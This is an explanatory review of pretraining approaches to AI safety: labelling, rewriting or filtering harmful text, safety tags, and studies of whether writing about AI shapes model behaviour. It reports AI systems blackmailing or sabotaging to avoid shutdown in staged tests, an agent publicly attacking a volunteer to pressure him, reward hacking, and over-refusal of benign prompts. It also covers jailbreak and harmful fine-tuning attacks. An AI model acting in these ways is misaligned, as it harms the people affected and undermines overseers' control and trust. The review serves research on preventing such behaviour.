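A developer who keeps toxic text in the corpus has to control its effects later, and steering is a difficult method to rely on. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompts and fine-tuning. In the 4chan experiment, steering did better than both on Toxigen, but the model was Olmo-1B, which is small and may not follow instructions well. A larger assistant might gain more from a prompt.

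Castillo and colleagues agree that pretraining should prepare a model for later control, but they change the architecture to do it. Their 3-billion-parameter model has a separate input that lists features the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. During pretraining the model learns to use this list to predict the text, and nothing in the text can overwrite the list. They report that this controls the model more strongly than prompts or steering do in comparable open models, and that it withstands attacks that defeat those methods. They pretrained on web pages selected for educational content, so good control doesn't always require much toxic text.

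The choice of method also affects who can use the model safely. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep steering on at all times. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch it off, which raises the model's Toxigen score from 41.4 to 49.5. DPO changes the parameters themselves, but Li and colleagues cite studies in which a simple shift in activations, or fine-tuning on harmless data, undid much of the effect of such training. They didn't test whether further fine-tuning makes their 4chan models toxic again more easily than clean ones, and a developer would need to know that before releasing one.

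The opposite approach has also had some success. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much individual pieces of training data contribute to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports that, in models of up to about a billion parameters, this reduced toxicity substantially, and more than recent alignment methods did, without making the models less useful. It attributes the models' greater robustness to their never having learned toxic representations, which the 4chan posts were supposed to strengthen. No one has compared the two approaches on the same model and tests. Such a comparison would take little compute, since each Olmo-1B run took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

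## Labelling and rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

The toxic posts in the 4chan experiment carried no label, so the model had to learn from the text alone what set them apart. A developer can also keep harmful text and label it as harmful during pretraining. The model still learns what insults look like, but it learns to expect them after that label. When people use the finished model, the developer supplies the label for acceptable text. In the mixture formula, this label is strong evidence of which voice is speaking, so it should lower the weight of the malicious voices.

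### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method, called conditional training, with four other ways of using a classifier's scores in pretraining. They took 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, split the documents into sentences, and used a small classifier called Detoxify to estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic. They then trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

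| Objective | What training does with a toxic sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard | Treats it like any other sentence |
| Filtering | Drops the whole document if its average score is bad enough, and repeats the remaining documents |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" label in front of it, and a "good" label in front of acceptable sentences |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of each of its tokens |
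| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights it by how its score compares with the score the model expected |

The two labels are extra tokens in the model's vocabulary. Training uses the ordinary loss, so the model learns to predict each sentence given its label.

Each model then wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt. Detoxify gave the standard model's texts an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the conditionally trained model's 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. This probably overstates the method's benefit, because Detoxify had also supplied the labels. The conditionally trained model was slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, so the labels didn't seem to make it less capable.

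Filtering was the strongest alternative. It ranked first or second at reducing unwanted output on three tasks: avoiding toxicity, avoiding personal data and following a style guide for Python code. But on the last two, it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues used closeness to GPT-3 as a measure of general ability.

A harder test used another language model to write prompts that would provoke toxic replies, with each of ten rounds building on the most successful prompts so far. The conditionally trained model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the standard one, but its toxicity score kept rising with no sign of levelling off. A "good" label makes toxic text less likely, but a provocative enough prompt can apparently make it likely again.

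Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the labels late. They took standard models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and switched them to conditional training for the rest. On personal data, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), the one with labels for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one with labels for the last tenth scored 0.0023. The models that got labels late also saw fewer of them, so this doesn't show that early labels matter more.

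### Labels in ordinary words

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA added plain-text labels to only part of the corpus. They cut the corpus into 2,000-token pieces and scored each piece with Perspective API. Their first method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" at the start of a piece. The second, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post."

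Only pieces with clearly high or low toxicity scores could get a label. About 4 per cent of pieces scored 0.5 or more, and 90 per cent of these got the toxic label. About 35 per cent scored below 0.1. Of these, 90 per cent got the non-toxic label under INST and 50 per cent under MEDA. The rest of the corpus stayed unchanged, so the model could learn from toxic text both with and without a label.

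The researchers had each model continue every opening from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation by an average of 61 per cent, and MEDA by 54 per cent. Filtering, which replaced the toxic pieces with clean ones, cut it by only 17 per cent. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST cut it by 69.5 per cent and filtering by 19.6 per cent.

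These large reductions depend on putting the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. Without it, they shrink to roughly 7 per cent for INST and 11 per cent for MEDA, which is less than filtering achieves. The labels therefore hardly change what the model does by default. They mostly let the developer control toxicity through the prompt, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to ask for toxic text. As with steering, the developer loses this control once anyone can download the model. Inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method, also ties bad behaviour to a cue.

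Rough labels worked better than precise ones. In one of the smaller models, using Perspective's exact scores reduced toxicity by 7 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the two fixed values. Perhaps the model saw each exact score too rarely to learn what it meant.

Filtering improved these models' detection of offensive text by 2.5 per cent on average, compared with 1.3 per cent for INST. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, filtering had made detection worse. But this filter was mild, and clean text replaced what it removed. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8 per cent worse.

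### How Safety Pretraining handles a harmful page

Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting to train SafeLM. How they treated each web page depended on its safety score, from 0 to 5. A page with mild swearing gets a 1, one with stereotypes or moderate violence gets a 3, and one with violent threats or instructions for a crime gets a 5.

GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on 10,000 of them. A second, larger model also scored pages using the same rubric, and the researchers used the higher of the classifier's score and the larger model's score. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Some candidates for the larger model were far too strict. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a student's description of motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the text jokes about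 the sun.

In recontextualisation, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages with scores from 1 to 3 in one of twelve formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The instructions require an explanation next to every sensitive idea, and every sentence has to be harmless even out of context. The rewriting produced over 100 billion tokens. Early prompts asked for summaries, which left out too much detail. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better.

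One of the originals is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption describes where the bodies of the Black victims are and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that it shows a lynching, that racism was often behind such killings, and that this is a painful part of the country's history. The rewrite adds a moral judgement, but the excerpt Maini and colleagues print doesn't mention the city, the year or the souvenir trade, so recontextualisation can also lose facts.

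Pages with a score of 4 or 5 become refusal dialogues. A user asks for something harmful based on the page, and an assistant politely declines, explains why, and may suggest an alternative. Names or occupations often replace "User" and "Assistant" to add variety. Llama then turns the dialogues into moral-education texts that read like articles on an educational website.

The last ingredient is the harmfulness tag, a special token that the researchers insert at random positions in unsafe text, about one position in twenty. It never appears in safe text, so the model learns to expect the tag when a passage is unsafe. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this expectation as an alarm:

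1. The program keeps several candidate continuations and extends each one with likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate y, it reads off p(tag | y), the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates for which this probability is highest.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most probable ones and repeats the process.

Conditional training puts the label before the text, so the label influences what follows. SafeBeam uses only the tag's probability, so the model doesn't have to write or read the tag.

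### What each part contributed

Before any post-training, a standard model completed 44 per cent of harmful texts and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent. After instruction tuning with some refusal examples, nearly all attacks failed on both. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind often wears away refusals, and the fall from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent in attack success refers to this final stage. They also measured how much each kind of data helped:

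| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral-education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Adding the tags lowered the rate to about 8 per cent. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

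Filtering alone made the model easier to attack, but the filter was so strict that a single mild swear word could exclude a page. The result is weak evidence about the effect of a filter that removes only pages scored 4 or 5.

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. The gain from refusal dialogues is unsurprising because the test counts refusals. The order in which the ingredients were added may also have affected the results, since each joined a mixture that already contained the earlier ones.

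### Problems that later tests found

Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports more over-refusal. SafeLM refused 33.2 per cent of benign prompts, while the paper's own models of the same size refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent. Giving SafeLM's base model different post-training lowered its refusal rate to 17.3 per cent but also made attacks more successful, so some of SafeLM's caution and resistance to attack came from its original post-training.

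The same paper audited the classifier that Maini and colleagues released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored 975 pages that the classifier had scored 5. It agreed with only 2.7 per cent of those scores and rated 61 per cent of the pages harmless or nearly so. Typical false alarms were source code, safety data sheets and domain ownership records. The audit used a different corpus and tested only one of SafeLM's two scorers, but SafeLM takes the higher of the two scores, so the second scorer can't correct a false alarm by the first. Many of the pages that became refusal dialogues may therefore have been harmless.

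Rewriting a harmless page by mistake does less damage than deleting it, because some of its content usually survives. Tagging it as harmful could do more damage, since this teaches the model to treat ordinary writing as dangerous. That might explain part of the over-refusal, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Safety pretraining can withstand later fine-tuning on mathematics, but someone who deliberately trains the model to misbehave can still undo it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests with harmful answers, and attack success rose above 75 per cent. It was above 60 per cent even with SafeBeam.

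### Verdicts and comments inside the text

Li and colleagues also object to the random placement of the tags, because a tag can appear before the language model has read the harmful sentence it marks. In their method, a small safety model labels each passage of about 100 words "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and they insert the label directly after the passage. They add an end-of-text token after every "Unsafe" label, which trains the language model to stop writing at that point. They label post-training data in the same format.

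They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way and compared it with one given verdicts only in post-training. The first model recognised 91 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 per cent for the second, and kept giving verdicts for longer under harmful fine-tuning.

The defence works best if the developer controls the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and made the model begin each answer with a verdict. Attacks then succeeded 0 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these two measures, which nobody can enforce on an open-weight model, the rates were 20.75 and 79.5 per cent.

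The researchers argue against relying on filtering and rewriting, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. In this world, saying "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as acceptable because a patient might need to know it, but telling someone which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers trained small models on different versions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then tried two ways of getting harmful answers from them.

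| Pretraining data | Harmful answers when the attacker writes the first word | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Although the filtered model's training data contained no harmful statements, the model could produce them by reversing acceptable ones. Removing every mention of a harmful effect from the data stopped this almost completely, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

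Rewriting did worse than filtering here, although it clearly helped in the SafeLM experiments. This is probably because the harm in this artificial world is a fact, and a warning that drug B causes heart failure still reveals that fact. The attacks on SafeLM mostly test whether a model is willing to help. Rewriting therefore seems better suited to bad conduct than to dangerous knowledge, for which O'Brien and colleagues got good results with deletion. However, the artificial world is very simple, and its models had only 135 million parameters.

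*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds comments to documents instead of labels. Each comment appears at a random point in a document and reflects on the preceding text in the first-person voice of an assistant, guided by a written set of values called a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 per cent of the training text. They appear in every document with a safety score of 3 or more and in an equal amount of harmless text. The model can't use a comment to predict the rest of the document.

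In experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, comments in the third person barely improved how well the model followed the constitution. Training on the comments but not on the harmful documents around them also barely helped, which fits the idea behind conditional training that a model gains something from learning to predict harmful text as long as a judgement comes with it. Commenting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, also weakened the effect.

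### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied when the SafeLM data entered the 600 billion tokens of training. Each model trained only on safe text until the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and, in one set of runs, tags were added after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. The "100 per cent" model never received them.

With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. The middle starts also did best after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at 20 per cent was best. With SafeBeam, a start at 0 per cent gave the safest results at all three stages, except against the GCG jailbreak, where the models with middle starts were safest.

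A plausible explanation for the SafeBeam result is that the method relies on the model's estimate of when a tag is likely, and a model that sees tags from the beginning has more practice at estimating this. This fits the finding that linear probes separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in the models that started earliest, especially those with tags. The advantage of a later start under ordinary decoding is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they didn't test this.

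An early start also didn't seem to harm general ability. The model that started at 0 per cent averaged 37.2 per cent on seven tests, compared with 36.1 per cent for the safe-only model. The gap was wider on trivia questions, where the two models scored 12.7 and 6.0 per cent respectively.

Changing the start time also changes the amount of safety data. A model that starts at 0 per cent trains on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20 per cent for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60 per cent for 240 billion. The researchers argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. But that could also happen if a medium amount of safety data is best, as a medium share of 4chan posts was in the earlier experiment.

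*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoids this problem. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another was trained on the same comments only in the last tenth. The early model did about 19 percentage points better on moral dilemmas in which an AI can choose a risky action such as deception. In smaller models with a fifth of the training data, the gap was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

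The early model did better on the dilemmas when post-training used answers in the same style as the comments, but most of this advantage disappeared with ordinary post-training data. Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems instead of comments, and got most of the benefit from the last tenth of training alone.

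## What stories and papers about AI teach a model about itself

Developers tell a trained model that it is an AI. If it uses the science fiction, news reports and research papers in its corpus to predict how an AI behaves, warnings about dangerous systems could help make the model dangerous. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Where the hypothesis came from

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, describes a language model as a simulator of many characters rather than a single agent with its own goals. Turner (2025) was concerned about safety writing in particular. He argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies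 on a small scale and, if the results held up, get a large developer to try them. A few months later the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *The Void* that developers had left the assistant's character largely undefined, so a model has to fill it in from what it knows, including what people have written about AI.

Fine-tuning experiments had already provided some evidence. Hu and colleagues, for example, had made a model cheat more often by training it on documents that described Claude as a cheat. But fine-tuning concentrates such documents at the end of training. A commenter on Turner's post said the more interesting test would be to scatter gloomy text through the pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

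### Training four models on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran that test and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in what their training data contained about AI.

The unfiltered model was trained on the ordinary data. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a hostile one, such as "kills" or "deceives". Tice and colleagues wanted the list to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing hostile machines or other hostile non-human minds, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3 per cent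 of pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of midtraining documents, which Tice and colleagues replaced by repeating other documents. The list also caught many harmless documents. One flagged podcast transcript mostly advertises a course on networking, though a guest also predicts "genocidal conflict" between humans and any equally intelligent species.

The other two models got the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. These documents were based on questions from the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written the test's 4,174 two-choice questions from texts about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from blogs, podcasts and *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a company that loses control of its AI. For each of these 2,671 questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and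 about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
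|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the rates a little further, to about 4 per cent on each set of questions. In Tice and colleagues' terms, the good documents changed the model's alignment prior, the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model shows when asked to play a given persona, in this case an AI. The extra documents about bad AI had a much weaker effect, and none on the held-out questions.

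The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to expect bad behaviour from AI. That model was also the most likely to choose an answer because of its position, which pulls the score towards 50 per cent. Some of the gap between it and the filtered model may therefore reflect how well each handled the question format.

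On a personality test, the base version of the filtered model also scored higher than that of the unfiltered model on undesirable traits such as manipulativeness, apparently because its answers were closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think this shows a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. That would help explain why filtering achieved less than adding good examples. A developer who deletes nearly all writing about AI also deletes the good and neutral examples from which a model could learn its role.

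The good documents may have helped partly because they closely resembled the test. The test questions were held out, which rules out simple memorising, but the same model wrote both the documents and the questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of dilemma. Two collections of fiction did much worse. One contained classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and the other contained stories about a virtuous being named only by a special token. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the words in long stories describe plot and scenery, and that a small model may struggle to apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a choice about resisting shutdown.

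### What remained after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the one trained with good documents 9 per cent. Without that prompt, the rates were 35 and 13 per cent. Another 730 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates.

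Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. Both versions used about half a billion tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as the models that received it throughout. These are the results on the questions with matching documents, with the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt after post-training:

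| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Good AI, at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad AI, at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Good and bad documents both changed the base models most when they came late in training. After post-training, the good documents worked equally well whether they had been spread throughout training or added only at the end. Developers can therefore add such documents to a base model they already have instead of training a new one.

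The model that trained on bad-AI documents throughout was the worst of the four main models before post-training, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues had argued about 4chan posts. Exposure alone does not seem to be enough, because the models that saw the bad documents late ended up worse than the unfiltered one. The early timing may matter, or the much larger number of documents, or the result may be an accident of training, since there was only one run of each kind. The model's misalignment had also started to fall early in midtraining, while it was still receiving bad-AI documents, which Tice and colleagues could not explain.

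General ability fell slightly. The average on seven tests was 49 per cent for the unfiltered model, 45 per cent with good documents throughout training, and 47 per cent when they came late. Most of the four-point drop came from two tests, one of easy science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. The model with bad documents throughout also lost three points, so the loss has little to do with whether the documents show good conduct. Each model was trained only once, so some of the loss could be chance.

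But the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently better. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model with good documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

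Such documents may also not be necessary for a good score on this test. Tice and colleagues ran it on finished public models of similar size. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 7.7 per cent of the time and Olmo 3 13.3 per cent. Olmo 3 was pretrained on more than ten times as much text as Tice and colleagues' own models and had more extensive post-training, so the comparison is rough. Still, OLMo 2 did slightly better than the model trained with good documents throughout. The unfiltered model's 34 per cent may be partly due to how weak it was and how little of its post-training dealt with deception or power-seeking. Its safety conversations mostly taught it to refuse dangerous or toxic requests.

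### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of an ordinary pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

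On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the good-AI model best and the bad-AI model worst. All three chose the aligned action much more often than in the earlier experiment, and the differences between them were smaller, especially on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not hold on seven tests of written replies. These included tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The good-AI and bad-AI models did about equally well on five of the seven. The good-AI model was less likely to blackmail, while the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained on neither set of documents. The researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject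 more salient to a model, however the AI in the text behaves.

The three versions did not differ significantly on average in agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions with tools. These tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. Further reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of documents on both the written and the agentic tests.

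The two studies agree where they used the same test, but differ on how much that test tells us. A two-choice question spells out the good and the bad action, and the synthetic documents describe AIs facing the same sort of choice. In an agentic task, the model has to recognize that cheating is possible and wrong, often while working on something else. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for such tasks, so their results can't show whether the benefit would have carried over to them.

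Other differences also limit how far the negative result generalises. OpenAI used somewhat less synthetic text than even the late versions of the earlier experiment, and far less than the models that received it throughout. It also followed the documents with a long stretch of training unrelated to good conduct. OpenAI's researchers say that safety training could compound the effect or interfere with it, and that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. They also warn that documents about AI tests could help a model recognise when it is being tested, which would improve its scores without improving its conduct.

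### How much pretraining matters

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued against the hypothesis while Claude 4 was current. Some readers of the group's *AI 2027* had complained that such scenarios might bring about what they describe. The group replied that pretraining influences a model's values only slightly, because post-training matters much more. Claude behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, although its training data is full of such characters. Even its faults, such as flattery, look like things that post-training rewarded.

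The group expected this imbalance to grow, citing an estimate that training on reasoning and problem-solving would rise from between 1 and 10 per cent of computation to about half by 2026. It admitted that a share of computation differs from a share of a model's values, but expected the two to be related. On this view, the greater danger is that training rewards success so heavily that a model comes to treat rules as obstacles.

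In response to the evidence from Hu and colleagues, the group pointed out that fine-tuning makes documents far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, and that realistic post-training removed most of the effect anyway. The later experiment by Tice and colleagues partly supports this argument. Documents about badly behaved AI barely changed the base model when they were scattered through pretraining, while a tenth as many at the end changed it a lot. But the effect of documents about well-behaved AI survived post-training even when they were spread over the whole of training, which is harder to reconcile with the argument.

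A reader replying to the AI Futures Project objected that post-training covers only some situations, and that in an unfamiliar one a model may fall back on characters from pretraining. Emergent misalignment is a good example, since a model presumably learned to associate insecure code with other bad behaviour before it was fine-tuned on such code. A model could likewise have learned from fiction that obedient robots secretly want to be free. The group answered a similar point about flattery by saying that human raters reward friendly, approving answers. The reader agreed but maintained that pretraining determines how else a flattering model behaves.

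This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that post-training governs ordinary conversations, but they differ on how often a model will meet situations that post-training didn't cover and what it will do in them. Neither position gives much reason to stop writing about AI risk. The group points out that one more story hardly changes a corpus that already has thousands, and that a developer worried about the effect can filter the data. It adds that if stories about bad AI do make models worse, a million stories about good AI should make them better.

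### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in staged scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, so a model acting as an agent reverted to what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

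As part of their evidence, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high with its own name. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character in particular. The result doesn't show that the bad conduct came from science fiction, since a model could also get the idea of blackmail from crime novels or from the scenario itself.

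The researchers then trained base models on documents before giving them ordinary chat data. Only 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. A larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

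About 12,000 more stories (30 million tokens) showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, handled criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

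Several things could explain why fiction had more effect in Anthropic's experiment than in the one by Tice and colleagues, where it did little. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories narrated the AI's reasons for acting well, whereas the AI in the earlier fiction was often a minor character. Anthropic's test scenarios also resemble fiction more than multiple-choice questions do. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, so training on better stories could plausibly change how it continues.

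The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, and trained all of them further in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with documents stayed ahead. OpenAI found no such lasting benefit, but its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, while Anthropic's pushed in the same direction as the documents. The main differences between the three studies are these:

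| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Size of o4-mini | Small and mid-sized Claude models |
| Added text | AI facing the dilemmas in the test | Documents from the same collection | Constitution documents and stories |
| Later training | Chat and preference data, some on safety | Reasoning, no safety | Chat data, then harmlessness training in some runs |
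| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice, chat and agentic tests | Staged agentic scenarios |
| Benefit | Large | Only on two-choice questions | Large |

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test, and credited a new dataset in which fictional AIs choose well and explain why. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The later models' scores are therefore better evidence, but they reflect many changes to Claude's training, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the stories contributed.

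The problem persists across the industry. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still running simulations to look for such failures in models from six developers, including its own. Anthropic (2026) also describes a real case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind.

### When later training points the other way

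Developers can't always make later training agree with the documents a model has already learned from. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. Two models then given the same ambiguous fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had described.

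In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues reproduced this effect in models with up to 110 billion parameters, then tried to make it fail. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When tested on cases where the motives conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if it had trained on the others.

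Changing 2 per cent of the examples undid most of this. With 164 examples that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the charter model followed its rules only 13 per cent of the time, despite 190 million tokens of charter documents. When the examples favoured the charter's choice instead, the cheapest-crew model's rate of following its own rule fell from 92 to 46 per cent. The difference may reflect an existing tendency in the models to save money.

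The documents also had only a weak effect on compliance with rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. For two such rules, charter documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without worked examples. This matters because developers would most like to use documents to teach conduct they can't demonstrate.

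Values such as honesty and kindness might hold up better than a fictional shipping charter, because a model already knows them from countless other texts. Most of these results also come from a single training run. But Baines and colleagues cite consistent findings from Cho and colleagues. In that work, documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure.

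The charter models whose behaviour had changed still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between a model's statements and its behaviour. They wanted to stop reward hacking from spreading into broader misbehaviour, which inoculation prompting can do by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. They tried to teach a 70-billion-parameter model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating.

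The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Across training runs, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The inoculation prompt prevented most of the harm in the same setting.

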